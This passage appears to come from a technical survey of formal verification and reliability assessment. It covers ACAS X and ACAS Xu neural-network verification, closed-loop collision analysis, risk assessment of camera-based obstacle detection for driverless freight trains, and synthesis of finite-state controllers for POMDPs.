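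Jeannin and colleagues compared the table of July 2014 with the version that assumes an immediate response. They tested 4,461,600 head-on states in which ACAS X had not yet given an advisory, and in 44,306 of them, about 1%, the table's advice did not meet the conditions for safety. The intruder was already too close for any advisory to help in 11,524 of these states, but a different advisory would have been safe in the other 32,782.

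In one example, the intruder is 4,000 feet away and 600 feet higher, and the two aircraft will pass each other in 20 seconds. The aircraft with ACAS X is climbing at 33 feet per second and the intruder is descending at 25. If both continue, the climbing aircraft will pass about 560 feet above the intruder. The table's advice is "do not climb". If the pilot levels off, the aircraft gains only about 70 feet more while the intruder descends 500, so they pass about 30 feet apart.

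This does not prove that ACAS X would cause a collision, because it could correct itself with a later advisory. It also sometimes delays a stronger alert deliberately, to avoid disturbing the pilot. The 1% is a share of grid points, not of real encounters. Still, the comparison gave the developers specific entries to examine, and they had found some of the same problems through simulation. Jeannin, Ghorbal and colleagues (2016) later took subsequent advisories into account in *A Formally Verified Hybrid System for Safe Advisories*. In *Formally Verified Next-generation Airborne Collision Avoidance Games in ACAS X*, Cleaveland, Mitsch and Platzer write that earlier analyses severely restricted how the intruder could manoeuvre. They model the encounter as a game instead.

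### Compressing the table into networks

ACAS Xu advises an unmanned aircraft to turn left or right, weakly or strongly, or reports that the aircraft is clear of conflict. Its lookup table takes up more than two gigabytes, which is a problem for certified aircraft computers. A research prototype replaced the table with 45 neural networks that need less than three megabytes in total. Each network covers one combination of the previous advisory and the time until the two aircraft reach the same height. It takes five inputs: the distance to the intruder, the direction to the intruder, the intruder's heading and the speeds of both aircraft. It gives each of the five advisories a score, and the system selects the one with the lowest score.

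The networks only approximate the table, so a proof about the table does not apply to them. Testing cannot rule out all errors, because the inputs vary continuously and a network could give a wrong output between two tested points.

*Reluplex* (Katz, Barrett and colleagues, 2017) introduced an algorithm that can check every input in a region. Each ACAS Xu network has six hidden layers of 50 neurons each. A neuron computes a weighted sum of its inputs and applies ReLU(x) = max(0, x). If the sum is positive, the neuron is active and passes it on; otherwise it is inactive and outputs zero. Once the state of every neuron is fixed, the network is a linear function, and the standard simplex algorithm can determine whether any input satisfies a set of linear conditions.

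To prove a requirement, the algorithm searches for an input that violates it. Consider a tiny network with one input x between −1 and 1, two hidden neurons and the output

y = max(0, x) + max(0, −x).

Suppose y must stay below 1.5. Each neuron outputs at most 1, which only shows that y is at most 2. The algorithm can then split the problem into two cases. If the first neuron is active, x is at least 0, the second neuron outputs 0 and y = x, which is at most 1. If the first neuron is inactive, y = −x, which is also at most 1. The requirement therefore holds for all of the infinitely many inputs.

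With 300 neurons there could be 2³⁰⁰ cases, far too many to list. Reluplex postpones the splitting. It treats the sum entering each neuron and the value leaving it as separate variables, which may temporarily be inconsistent, and repeatedly adjusts them to correct this. It splits on a neuron only after correcting it five times. It also keeps calculating tighter limits on the variables, which often show that a neuron can have only one state. Katz and colleagues often found that after they had split on about 10% of the neurons, the limits determined the states of all the rest. They also prove that the problem is NP-complete, so it remains very hard in the worst case.

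One of their requirements, property 3, covers an intruder that is straight ahead and approaching. It applies to all inputs where

- the distance is between 1,500 and 1,800 feet,
- the intruder lies within 0.06 radians (3.4 degrees) of straight ahead,
- its heading is within about 2.4 degrees of directly opposite,
- the speeds are at least 980 feet per second for the aircraft with ACAS Xu and 960 for the intruder.

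In this region, "clear of conflict" must never have the lowest score. Reluplex searched for an input that violates this property and found none in the 42 networks to which it applies. The proofs took 7.8 hours in total, or about 11 minutes per network. The table lists this result and some others.

| Requirement | Networks | Result | Time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Distant and much slower intruder: score for "clear of conflict" stays below a limit | 45 | Proof for 41, no answer in time for 4 | 110 hours for the proofs |
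| Same situation: "clear of conflict" never has the worst score | 36 | Proof for 1, counterexamples for 35 | 23 hours |
| Property 3 | 42 | Proof for all | 7.8 hours |
| Large vertical separation: never a strong turn | 1 | No answer in time | – |
| Large vertical separation after "weak left": "clear of conflict" or "weak left" | 1 | Counterexample | 11 hours |

The developers decided that the 35 counterexamples were acceptable. The networks strongly favour repeating their previous advisory, even when the intruder is far away, so the requirement was too strict. The counterexample in the last row was a real fault. The network disagreed with the original table on that input, and retraining was to correct it. Katz and colleagues note that Reluplex uses ordinary floating-point arithmetic. They monitored the rounding errors but could not guarantee that these never affected a result.

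### Collisions in the closed loop

Property 3 does little to prevent a near collision. The aircraft approach each other at 1,940 feet per second or more, so from 1,800 feet they meet in less than a second. A strong turn changes the heading by three degrees per second, which in that time moves the aircraft about 20 feet to the side. Avoiding a near collision requires 500 feet. If the aircraft are at the same height, they will have a near collision even though the network satisfies the property. The outcome depends on the advice that the networks gave many seconds earlier and how the aircraft responded to it.

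Bak and Tran (2022), in *Neural Network Compression of ACAS Xu Early Prototype is Unsafe*, therefore analysed the closed loop of networks and aircraft. They assumed, in the system's favour, that its sensors are perfect, the aircraft follows each advisory immediately, and the intruder flies straight at constant speed. Neither weather nor a slow pilot could explain a failure under these conditions.

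They first rounded the aircraft's positions, speeds and heading to a grid before passing them to the networks. Within a grid cell a network then always gives the same advisory, so it is enough to run it once per cell, regardless of its size or structure. They then worked backwards from the near collisions:

1. Divide all near collisions into small sets according to position, speed, heading and previous advisory. The first attempt had 1,267,200 sets.
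2. For each set, compute exactly where the aircraft could have been one second earlier.
3. Keep only the cells in which the networks would actually have given the advisory that leads to the set.
4. Repeat until no cells remain, or until the aircraft are more than 60,760 feet apart, beyond the range of the system.

If no cells remain for any set, the rounded system is safe. If the search gets beyond 60,760 feet, it has found a complete encounter that ends in a near collision. Bak and Tran replayed such encounters without rounding to see whether the original networks also failed, and they usually found a failure within a minute.

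In one encounter, the networks commanded a turn as soon as the intruder came into range, but the aircraft was too slow to get out of the way. In another, the aircraft was already moving away from the intruder's path when the networks turned it back. A third lasted 159 seconds and ended in a collision, probably because of how the networks receive angles. When an intruder crosses directly behind the aircraft, its measured direction can jump from −180 to 180 degrees. The two values mean the same direction, but they lie at opposite ends of the network's input range. A few seconds before the collision, this jump coincided with a switch from a weak left turn to a strong right one.

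None of these failures contradicts the Reluplex proofs, because a property such as property 3 concerns a single use of one network, while an encounter involves a long series of advisories, each of which determines which network runs next. A network can also violate one of its properties without causing a collision, as the 35 acceptable counterexamples suggest. To derive safety from properties of the networks, an engineer would need both properties that cover every stage of an encounter and a proof that aircraft obeying them stay apart. Jeannin's safe regions provide such a set for vertical advisories, because KeYmaera checked that any system that keeps to them avoids collisions under the stated assumptions.

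Bak and Tran proved that the rounded system is safe for part of the operating range, when the aircraft with ACAS Xu flies at 1,000 to 1,200 feet per second. The proof required checking 3.7 million cases, which took 32 minutes. At 964 feet per second, just below that range, they found that the original networks allowed a near collision. The proof applies only to the rounded system, so an engineer relying on it would have to build the rounding into the product. It also checks for collisions only once a second. Two aircraft approaching head-on at 2,000 feet per second cross the 1,000-foot danger zone in half a second, so a collision could occur between checks. Bak and Tran say that the method could be extended to continuous time.

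They also ran 100 batches of 1.5 million random simulations for aircraft at the same height. Each batch contained about 17 near collisions on average, nearly all between a slow aircraft and a fast intruder. In these near collisions, the aircraft with ACAS Xu flew at 452 feet per second at most, whereas the backward search found a near collision at 882. The simulations drew speeds and directions uniformly from the whole operating range, so 17 in 1.5 million is not an estimate for real traffic, and the backward search does not measure how often near collisions occur. All these results concern an early research prototype, not a product in service.

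### Larger networks

One ACAS Xu network has about 13,000 weights. Verification programs have improved greatly since 2017, and many now use a method called branch and bound. The program calculates limits on the network's output over a region of inputs. If the limits neither prove nor disprove the property, the program splits the region, or splits on the state of a neuron as in the small example above, and recalculates the limits for each part. Modern programs process many parts at once on graphics processors.

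The programs compete every year in VNN-COMP, the International Verification of Neural Networks Competition. Teams run their programs on hardware of equal cost and must choose their settings before the organisers publish the final test problems. *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)* (Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues, 2025) reports that eight teams took part and that there were 16 regular and 9 extended sets of problems. The 2022 competition already included VGG-16, an image classifier with about 138 million weights, roughly 10,000 times as many as an ACAS Xu network.

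However, the number of weights in a network is a poor measure of what a verification program can prove about it. Requirements for image classifiers typically cover only very small changes to one image. Within that range most neurons have only one possible state, so the program has few neurons to split into cases. The requirement on strong turns that Reluplex could not settle involved only 300 neurons, but it covered every distance, direction and speed in the operating range. A proof about VGG-16 and a few hundred images would also leave nearly all other images unchecked.

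Most of these problems concern a network on its own. Another competition, ARCH-COMP, has a category that complements VNN-COMP by covering closed loops with neural networks (Sasaki, 2026). The distinction is becoming less sharp, since the 2026 VNN-COMP included the taxiing controller joined to an image generator.

### The probability of a bad output

A proof that a network is correct for all inputs fails if even one input, however unlikely, gives a bad output. An engineer may also want to know how often a network gives a bad output when its inputs follow a known distribution. In *Solving Probabilistic Verification Problems of Neural Networks using Branch and Bound* (2024), Boetius and colleagues adapt branch and bound to this question.

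The small network from before shows the principle. Suppose that x is equally likely to be anywhere between −1 and 1, and that an output above 0.8 is bad. The program divides the inputs into intervals and calculates limits on y in each. An interval is good if y cannot exceed 0.8, bad if y always exceeds it, and undecided otherwise. The total probability of the bad intervals is a lower bound on the answer, and adding the undecided intervals gives an upper bound. Splitting the undecided intervals in half brings the bounds together:

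| Length of the smallest intervals | Lower bound | Upper bound |
|---|---|---|
| 1/2 | 0 | 0.5 |
| 1/4 | 0 | 0.25 |
| 1/8 | 0.125 | 0.25 |
| 1/16 | 0.1875 | 0.25 |
| 1/32 | 0.1875 | 0.21875 |

The true probability is 0.2. If the requirement allows bad outputs with a probability of up to 0.3, the program can stop at the second row.

Unlike an estimate from samples, these bounds need no confidence level. But computing them takes more work as the number of inputs grows. Dividing each of the five ACAS Xu inputs into 16 parts gives about a million boxes, and doing the same for 20 inputs gives about 10²⁴. Splitting only the undecided boxes avoids much of this work, but sampling is still more practical for raw images.

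The bounds also hold for only one operational profile, whereas a proof of property 3 covers every input in its region, so it holds over any airport and in any traffic.

A bound on bad advisories also does not bound collisions, because the next advisory may correct a single bad one. As with the camera's misses, the danger depends on whether the errors come singly or in long runs.

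## Obstacle detection for driverless freight trains

A driverless freight train has nobody on board to notice a car stuck on a level crossing. Platform doors and secured tracks keep most obstacles away from driverless metros, but freight trains run on open lines. In *Probabilistic Risk Assessment of an Obstacle Detection System*, Gleirscher, Haxthausen and Peleska (2023) calculated how often an automatic detector on a freight train would miss an obstacle. They concluded that cameras alone could meet a strict safety target, even if every image-recognition program in the system missed 4% of obstacles.

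### Six channels and two layers of voting

The system has three modules, each with two channels. Every channel has its own camera, processor board, power supply and wiring. In each module, one channel recognises obstacles with a neural network and the other with conventional image processing, which involves no learning.

A voter in each module reports an obstacle as soon as either channel does. If the channels give different distances, the voter uses the shorter one, and if they disagree for long, it signals a fault. Another voter compares the three modules and brakes the train unless they all agree. Unless a voter fails, the system therefore misses an obstacle only when all six channels miss it.

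This arrangement makes false alarms more likely, because any one channel can stop the train. If each channel raised a false alarm once every 100 hours, at different times from the others, the train would stop unnecessarily about every 17 hours. The risk assessment leaves out these unnecessary stops, because its model covers only situations in which an obstacle is present or the images are badly degraded.

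### Safety integrity levels

Engineers grade safety functions by safety integrity level (SIL), from 1 to 4. For a function that operates continuously, the general standard IEC 61508 attaches a range of dangerous failure rates to each level:

| Level | Dangerous failures per hour | Average time between failures at the upper limit |
|---|---|---|
| SIL 1 | 10⁻⁶ to 10⁻⁵ | 11 years |
| SIL 2 | 10⁻⁷ to 10⁻⁶ | 114 years |
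| SIL 3 | 10⁻⁸ to 10⁻⁷ | 1,140 years |
| SIL 4 | 10⁻⁹ to 10⁻⁸ | 11,400 years |

Gleirscher and colleagues adopt SIL 3, with a tolerable rate of 10⁻⁷ per hour, for the hazard that the system reports a clear track when an obstacle is present. They chose this level because a freight train collision endangers fewer people than a passenger train collision. They expect the official figure for driverless trains, which the railway standards do not yet set, to be no stricter.

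A SIL also comes with recommended development practices, but following them does not prove that a product achieves the corresponding failure rate. Littlewood and Strigini (2011), in *Validation of ultra-high dependability…*, find it astonishing that engineers who use IEC 61508 still disagree about what they can conclude when a team has followed the practices.

### From error rates to a hazard rate

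The assessment begins with a fault tree, which has the missed obstacle at the top and, below it, the combinations of failures that could cause it. Either the two channels of a module disagree and the voter handles the disagreement wrongly, or both channels fail together. The lower levels contain camera faults, recognition errors, broken communication links and power failures.

The authors then use the fault tree to check that their continuous-time Markov chain model of one module includes every relevant failure. In each processing cycle, the channels take a picture, look for an obstacle and pass their results to the voter. Each step has a correct and a faulty outcome. For example, if an obstacle is visible, the network channel recognises it with probability 1 − pₙ and misses it with probability pₙ.

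The model is parametric. As with FACT in the taxiing study, the result is a formula for the module's failure probability, here in terms of pₙ and the conventional channel's miss rate p_c, and an engineer can insert the rates later. With realistic values, camera and voter faults hardly matter, and the probability is approximately

P(module misses an obstacle) = pₙ · p_c.

The authors insert 0.04 for both miss rates and assume that an obstacle or badly degraded images occur twice in 24 hours. The calculation is then

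one module: 0.04 · 0.04 = 0.0016

all three modules: 0.0016³ ≈ 4.1 × 10⁻⁹

hazard rate: (2/24) · 4.1 × 10⁻⁹ ≈ 3.4 × 10⁻¹⁰ per hour.

This is about 290 times lower than the tolerable rate. A single module would have a hazard rate of 1.3 × 10⁻⁴ per hour, about 1,300 times too high. (The paper gives 6 × 10⁻⁵ for a single module, which does not follow from its own inputs, but the slip does not affect the final result.)

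The 0.04 miss rate is an assumption, not a measurement made on a train. It is based on published error rates, which suggested that neither kind of image recognition could yet get below 0.02. Even if every channel missed 10% of obstacles, the same calculation would give 8.3 × 10⁻⁸ per hour, still within the target. The conclusion depends much more on multiplying six miss rates together, which is valid only if the channels miss obstacles independently.

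The paper also assumes that the train travels at no more than 120 km/h, because it found no reliable error rates for higher speeds. It assumes that developers build the hardware and software to SIL 4, so the model leaves out ordinary programming errors. Fog, snow and sandstorms can affect all the cameras at once, but the paper assumes that at least one channel in a module will detect the poor images and trigger an emergency stop.

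### Searching for overlooked obstacles

The paper also proposes a way to test for obstacles that a trained network systematically misses. It divides the images that the network recognises as obstacles into classes. Two images belong to the same class if one can change gradually into the other without the network's output ever switching to "no obstacle". For the conventional program, two images belong to the same class if they follow the same path through the code.

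A tester draws random obstacle images from a large database until every class has appeared. This is the coupon collector's problem, which asks how many packets a collector must buy to get every picture card. If class i appears with probability pᵢ, the expected number of draws is

E(X) = ∫₀^∞ [1 − Π (1 − e^(−pᵢx))] dx, with the product taken over all classes.

For 100 equally common classes, this gives about 519 images. To look for a kind of obstacle that the network overlooks, the tester adds an imaginary class with a small probability and calculates how many more images would almost certainly include it. If none of these images contains such an obstacle, the tester concludes that no overlooked kind is as common as the imaginary class.

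Gleirscher and colleagues prefer this method to counting errors in a random sample, which needs a very large sample when errors are rare. But their method also needs a very large sample to find a rare kind of obstacle that has been overlooked. If that kind makes up one in 10,000 obstacles, a random sample needs about 30,000 images to have a 95% chance of containing it, however the tester classifies the rest. The classes are more useful for showing that the test has covered the different ways in which the network recognises an obstacle. *A Stochastic Approach to Classification Error Estimates in Convolutional Neural Networks* (Peleska, Brüning and colleagues, 2023) makes this argument for its version of the test, which adds an upper confidence limit on the network's remaining error probability.

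### Trials without failure

The figure of 30,000 images follows from a general rule. If a system fails with probability p in each of n independent trials, the chance of seeing no failure is (1 − p)ⁿ. The 95% upper bound is the value of p at which this chance falls to 5%:

(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05, so p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n) ≈ 3/n.

The 3 is −ln 0.05, rounded from 2.996. For a system that runs continuously, hours replace trials. Showing that a failure rate is below 10⁻⁷ per hour takes 30 million hours without failure, or about 3.4 years for a thousand trains running day and night. Showing that it is below 10⁻⁹ per hour takes 3 billion hours, or about 342 years for the same fleet.

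Those figures assume no failures. One failure raises the bound from about 3/n to 4.7/n. If engineers then repair the fault, the earlier hours no longer count in full, because the repair may have introduced a new fault.

In *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software* (1993), Butler and Finelli examined ways to shorten the testing of software whose probability of failure during a ten-hour flight must not exceed 10⁻⁹. Even with 10,000 copies under test, the first failure would take 114 years on average to appear. Reliability growth models are meant to avoid such long tests by extrapolating from how a program improves as programmers remove its bugs. In one experiment, the failure probability per input fell from 0.98 to 0.0008 over five repairs. If that trend continued, they calculated, the program would meet the target after 23 repairs, but finding the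 last bug alone would take about 340,000 years.

They identify an exception for a system that rarely receives an input, since it may be testable much faster than it operates. If it receives one input a day and a test takes a tenth of a second, they calculate that testing would take about 1.3 years. They exclude flight control, which processes ten or more inputs per second.

Obstacle detection partly fits the exception. With two obstacles a day, a hazard rate of 10⁻⁷ per hour allows the complete system to miss 1.2 in every million. Showing this with 95% confidence requires detecting 2.5 million obstacles without a miss. At ten tests per second, a computer could process them in about 70 hours, but someone would have to collect 2.5 million different obstacles that represent those on real tracks. Littlewood and Strigini argued similarly in 2011 that faster computers had made very long simulated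 tests practical, so the main doubt had shifted to whether the test equipment was trustworthy.

Their original argument, in Littlewood and Strigini (1993), in *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems*, uses Bayesian statistics to ask what a person should believe after a successful test. Someone who starts with essentially no opinion and sees t₀ hours without failure should expect another t hours without failure with probability

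t₀ / (t₀ + t).

After 1,000 hours without failure, this gives a 50% chance of another 1,000 failure-free hours and only a 0.1% chance of another million. Anyone who is much more confident must have had good reasons before the test began. A developer's record is one such reason, but a weak one. If ten earlier products all met their targets, and the tester had no prior opinion of the developer, the next product has an 11/12 chance of meeting its target. A proof about a model of the product can also add confidence. Littlewood and Strigini found that combining all this evidence helped, but not enough to justify claims such as 10⁻⁹ failures per hour for complex software.

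They did not consider such a target excessive, because a rate of 10⁻⁹ per flying hour still means roughly a 10% chance of at least one catastrophic failure across 1,000 aircraft in service for 30 years. They later stressed that they had not proposed a fixed limit on what engineers can demonstrate, since the limit depends on the system and the available evidence.

### Do independent programs fail independently?

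Redundancy could avoid these enormous tests if failures were independent. An engineer could then measure a miss rate of 4% with a few thousand images and multiply to get a tiny failure probability. Butler and Finelli show how much depends on independence with an example of three programs that vote once per second, each giving a wrong output with probability 10⁻⁶. The probability that at least two fail together during an hour is about 10⁻⁸ if they fail independently, but could be anywhere from zero to about 10⁻² if they don't.

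Knight and Leveson tested the assumption in *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming* (1986). Twenty-seven students at two universities each wrote a program to decide from radar data whether to launch an interceptor against a missile. They all worked from the same specification and were told not to discuss it with each other. After each program had passed 200 acceptance tests, the researchers ran them all on the same million random inputs and compared the outputs with those of a trusted reference program.

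Six of the programs never failed, and 23 were correct on more than 99.9% of inputs, but on some inputs eight programs failed together. The Shape of Code's *Reliability via N-version programming?* (2026) reports that two or more programs failed together on 1,255 inputs, when about 127 would be expected if the programs failed independently. It also describes a 2026 repetition by Ron, Baudry and Monperrus, who had AI coding agents write the programs. The 13 Pascal programs that passed the acceptance test had 426 joint failures, compared with about six expected.

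Littlewood and Strigini explain that developing programs separately is not enough to make their failures independent, because some inputs are harder than others. When one program fails, the input is probably difficult, so the other programs are more likely to fail on it too. They also note that in experiments, several versions together were still more reliable than one, though by much less than if their failures had been independent.

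These experiments tested conventional programs, so they do not show how strongly errors are linked between image-recognition networks. But some images are harder than others. TaxiNet, for example, misjudged the heading of a centred, straight aircraft far more often in the dark than in bright light, and a second network might well make errors on the same dark taxiway. Networks trained on similar image collections could also miss the same unusual objects.

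### When some obstacles are harder to see

The effect on a module with two channels is easy to calculate. Suppose that each channel misses 2% of ordinary obstacles but 42% of hard ones, such as a dark object at dusk, and that 5% of obstacles are hard. The overall miss rate is still

0.95 · 0.02 + 0.05 · 0.42 = 0.04.

If the channels fail independently for a given kind of obstacle, the probability that both miss is

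0.95 · 0.02² + 0.05 · 0.42² ≈ 0.0092.

This is almost six times the 0.0016 in the risk assessment. In general, the average of a square exceeds the square of the average by the variance, so any variation in difficulty shared by the channels increases the number of joint misses. Using the same rates for all six channels makes the difference much larger:

| | Every obstacle equally hard | 5% of obstacles hard |
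|---|---|---|
| Miss rate of each channel | 0.04 | 0.04 |
| Both channels of a module miss | 0.0016 | 0.0092 |
| All six channels miss | 4.1 × 10⁻⁹ | 2.7 × 10⁻⁴ |
| Hazard rate per hour | 3.4 × 10⁻¹⁰ | 2.3 × 10⁻⁵ |

The hazard rate in the last column is about 230 times the tolerable rate. The proportion of hard obstacles is invented, but a much smaller proportion could also make the hazard rate too high. If one obstacle in 100,000 were invisible to every camera, those obstacles alone would produce a hazard rate of 8 × 10⁻⁷ per hour, eight times the tolerable rate.

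Gleirscher and colleagues recognise that engineers must show that the channels' misses are independent. They propose using an existing algorithm to find the pixels that were essential to each channel's decision, then a χ² test to check whether the two sets of pixels vary independently. They conclude that if the pixel sets are independent, the misses are too. This conclusion is doubtful. Two channels that correctly recognise a car on the left of an image will probably both rely on pixels on the left, so a pair whose misses are independent could fail the test. Two channels could also rely on different parts of the image and still both miss an object in poor light.

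Counting joint misses would be more direct. In 10,000 images of different obstacles, two independent channels that each miss 4% would both miss about 16, while two channels from the example would both miss about 92. About three obstacles would be missed by all six channels, enough to reject the claimed hazard rate. But if the test found no obstacle that all six missed, the upper bound on the probability of such a miss would still be 3 in 10,000, about 250 times what the target allows. Butler and Finelli observed that an experiment of feasible length cannot establish independence at the failure rates that matter most, although it can disprove it.

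The railway standard EN 50129 accepts redundancy as protection only against random hardware faults. The authors acknowledge that it does not accept redundancy as protection against errors a network has learned, and they propose certifying the detector under ANSI/UL 4600, a newer standard for autonomous products. Seisenberger, ter Beek and colleagues (2022) likewise say in *Safe and Secure Future AI-Driven Railway Technologies* that current European railway standards are not in general sufficient for certifying AI-based systems. A different standard can permit the argument from redundancy, but engineers would still need evidence about joint misses.

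Gleirscher and colleagues suggest adding radar and lidar, which measures distance with laser light, to reduce the hazard rate further. These sensors could remove some shared causes of failure. Lidar supplies its own light, so darkness that disables all six cameras need not affect it. Heavy snow could still impair both lidar and the cameras, and a small object might escape every sensor, so engineers would also have to measure joint misses for the new combination.

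## Robots that act on incomplete information

A train that detects an obstacle only has to brake, but a robot often has to choose among many actions without knowing exactly where it is. Katoen's robot must leave the labyrinth without hitting other robots. Katoen and Steffen write that it must also take as few steps as possible, to save energy. If it always knew where every robot was, this would be an ordinary Markov decision process (MDP), and a model checker could compute the best policy. But the robot may not know its own position, because many corridors look alike to its sensors.

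### Signals instead of states

A partially observable MDP (POMDP) is an MDP with a finite set of observations and a function that assigns an observation to each state. The policy receives only the observation, which several states may share, so it must choose its action from the history of observations and earlier actions. Modellers can represent a noisy sensor by adding states that record what the sensor reported.

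*Synthesizing POMDP Policies* (Chakraborty, Majumdar and colleagues, 2026) gives a small example in which a robot starts at the left end of a row of four grey cells in a grid. Its sensor reports only the colour of the current cell. Each move succeeds with probability 0.9; otherwise the robot stays where it is. It must never enter a red cell or leave the grid. From the last grey cell, it can safely move up to a blue cell and back forever.

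The robot cannot tell from the colour whether a move along the row has succeeded, but it can calculate how likely it is to be in each cell. This probability distribution is called a belief. After three attempts to move right, the belief is 0.729 for the last grey cell, 0.243 for the third, 0.027 for the second and 0.001 for the first. In general, if the robot has belief b, takes action a and then observes z, its new belief in a state t that produces z is

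b′(t) = Σ b(s) · P(s, a, t) / P(z), summed over all states s,

where P(z) is the probability of observing z after that action. For states that do not produce z, the new belief is zero.

The belief contains everything in the history that matters for later decisions. Replacing the states with beliefs therefore turns a POMDP into an MDP without hidden information, but this MDP can have infinitely many states. In a longer grey corridor, for example, every attempt to move right would produce a new belief.

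This makes planning much harder than in an ordinary MDP. The problem is undecidable, meaning that no algorithm, however long it runs, can determine for every POMDP and every threshold whether some policy keeps the robot safe with a probability above the threshold. Roughly, the probabilities in a belief can act as unlimited memory. A specially built POMDP could store the number n as the probability 1/2ⁿ, and its actions could change that number as a computer program would. A general planning algorithm could then determine whether any given program ever stops, which Alan Turing proved impossible.

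Chakraborty and colleagues prove that for safety, a finite memory is nevertheless enough. If any policy stays safe with probability above a threshold, then so does one with finite memory. Their argument has three steps:

1. A run that stays safe for ever will, with probability one, reach a belief from which some policy can guarantee safety.
2. If the probability of staying safe exceeds the threshold, the probability of reaching such a belief within d steps must also exceed it for some finite d.
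3. A controller can therefore remember the first d steps and then switch to the guaranteed policy, which itself needs only finite memory.

An algorithm could try every finite controller in order of size and would eventually find a suitable one if one existed. But if none existed, the search would never end, and the engineer could not tell whether to keep waiting.

### Controllers with a small memory

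A finite-state controller has a fixed number of memory nodes. For each pair of node and observation, it specifies an action and the next node. In the grid example, four nodes are enough. The robot moves right in the first three nodes, and in the fourth it moves up from grey and down from blue. The robot reaches the last grey cell on schedule with probability 0.9³ = 0.729, and it then stays safe.

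Such a controller is easy to verify because it turns the POMDP into a finite Markov chain. Each state of the chain is a pair (s, n), where s is the state of the world and n is the memory node. With γ for the table of actions and η for the table of next nodes, the chain moves from (s, n) to (t, m) with probability

P(s, γ(n, z), t) if m = η(n, z), and 0 otherwise,

where z is the observation in s. A POMDP with 1,000 states and a controller with three nodes produce at most 3,000 pairs, and a model checker solves the usual equations for them. It uses the hidden states only for this calculation. The robot itself never needs them.

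Finding a good controller is still difficult. With k nodes, A actions and Z observations, there are (A · k)^(k · Z) possible controllers. For four actions and six observations, this gives 4,096 controllers with one node, about 69 billion with two, and more than 10¹⁹ with three. *Constrained and Robust Policy Synthesis with Satisfiability-Modulo-Probabilistic-Model-Checking* (2025) describes the search for a deterministic controller of fixed size as NP-complete, so it can always be solved in principle, unlike the general planning problem.

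Katoen and researchers in Brno and Nijmegen developed a program called PAYNT that can reject whole groups of controllers without checking each one. Andriushchenko, Češka and colleagues (2022) describe the method in *Inductive Synthesis of Finite-State Controllers for POMDPs*. For each group, PAYNT builds an ordinary MDP in which the policy may see the true state. The best result in this MDP is at least as good as that of any controller in the group, so PAYNT discards the group if this result is too poor. If the best policy chooses the same action in all states that give the same observation, it is already a valid controller. Otherwise PAYNT finds an observation for which the policy chooses different actions, splits the group at that observation and repeats the calculation.

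The same calculation shows where memory would help. In a small slippery maze, the robot had to go right from one cell and left from another that looked the same. No controller without memory could guarantee reaching the exit. PAYNT added a second memory node for the observation these two cells share, then one for another ambiguous observation, and found a controller that reached the exit in 7.17 steps on average.

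PAYNT performs worse when there are many observations. On a problem with 1,645 observations, in which a rover collects rock samples, PAYNT's controller had an average cost of 42, while Storm found one with a cost of 20. Unlike PAYNT, Storm follows the robot's possible beliefs up to some depth and estimates the rest with a simple controller.

In *Search and Explore* (2023), Andriushchenko, Bork and colleagues combined the two methods in a program called SAYNT. Storm uses PAYNT's controllers to improve its estimates for beliefs it has not explored, and PAYNT uses Storm's policies to choose which actions to try first. The table gives the best controller each program found within 15 minutes, except that PAYNT's result for the drone comes from a shorter run. The last column gives a proven limit that no controller can beat.

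| Problem | States | Storm | PAYNT | SAYNT | Limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hallway: average steps | 61 | 12.55 | 15.54 | 12.55 | 11.5 |
| Lanes+: average steps | 2,741 | 18,870 | 8,223 | 4,805 | 4,805 |
| Refuel-20: probability of success | 6,834 | 0.15 | 0.02 | 0.24 | 0.99 |
| Drone-8-2: probability of success | 13,000 | 0.68 | 0.90 | 0.96 | 0.99 |

The combined program found the optimal controller for Lanes+, a problem its developers built to challenge both methods. For Refuel-20, it raised the best success rate in the comparison from 15% to 24%, which is still too low to be of much use. A much better controller may exist, since the upper limit on the success rate is 99%. An engineer who requires a 95% success rate could use the drone controller without knowing the optimum, but could not tell whether any controller for Refuel-20 would meet that requirement.

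Small controllers often perform somewhat worse. In the hallway, the best controller needed a table of about 2,000 entries, while one with 86 entries took about three more steps on average. An engineer might still prefer the smaller one because people can inspect 86 entries.

Chakraborty and colleagues use a sampling-based planner to suggest actions. Their program queries the planner on various histories and builds a small controller that agrees with the answers. Storm then checks the controller. In the grid example, the first controller always moved right and soon left the grid. Storm returned the path that led out, the program queried the planner about decisions along that path, and the second controller was the one with four nodes. It met the requirement of staying safe with probability above 0.7. The planner offers no guarantee, but none is needed because Storm checks every controller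 before use.

### Extracting a controller from a network

Deep reinforcement learning can handle larger problems. A recurrent neural network, which carries information from one step to the next, can learn from simulated runs which parts of the history to keep. But its memory consists of continuous values, so combining it with a POMDP does not generally produce a finite Markov chain.

In *Finite-State Controllers for (Hidden-Model) POMDPs using Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Hudák, Galesloot and colleagues (2026) extract a finite controller from such a network. They first train the network in a simulator based on the known POMDP and record the actions it takes. They then train a second network to imitate these actions, but restrict its memory to a small number of values. They run this second network once for every combination of memory value and observation to produce the controller's complete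 table. Storm then computes the controller's exact performance in the model.

The table compares this method with SAYNT. The network and controller results are averages over the middle half of ten training runs, and the network results are estimates from simulation. Higher values are better.

| Problem | States | SAYNT | Network | Extracted controller |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rocks-16: score | 11,000 | −36.91 | −48.17 | −48.70 |
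| Intercept-16: probability of success | 130,000 | 0.80 | 1.00 | 0.99 |
| Evade-n17: probability of success | 314,000 | 0.58 | 0.85 | 0.84 |
| Drone-2-8-1: probability of success | 520,000 | 0.40 | 0.61 | 0.58 |

All four extracted controllers had three memory nodes. On the larger problems, they were much better than SAYNT's controllers and nearly as good as the networks. Each network estimate used 512 simulated runs, so by Hoeffding's inequality it is accurate to within about 0.06 at the 95% confidence level. For a single network, the difference between 0.61 and 0.58 could therefore be due to chance.

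The exact value that Storm computes applies to the extracted controller. The network may behave differently after a history that did not occur in the recorded runs, so an engineer who wants to rely on Storm's result has to run the robot with the controller instead of the network. The controller also needs less computation, since it only looks up entries in a table.

Hudák and colleagues extended the method to sets of POMDPs that represent different versions of the environment. After each round of training, a program finds the version in which the extracted controller performs worst and adds it to the training set. On a drone problem with 3,200 versions, the controllers succeeded with an average probability of 0.59 in their worst version. An earlier method achieved 0.01, but its calculations were so slow that it had to use controllers without memory. The earlier method did better on two small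 problems.

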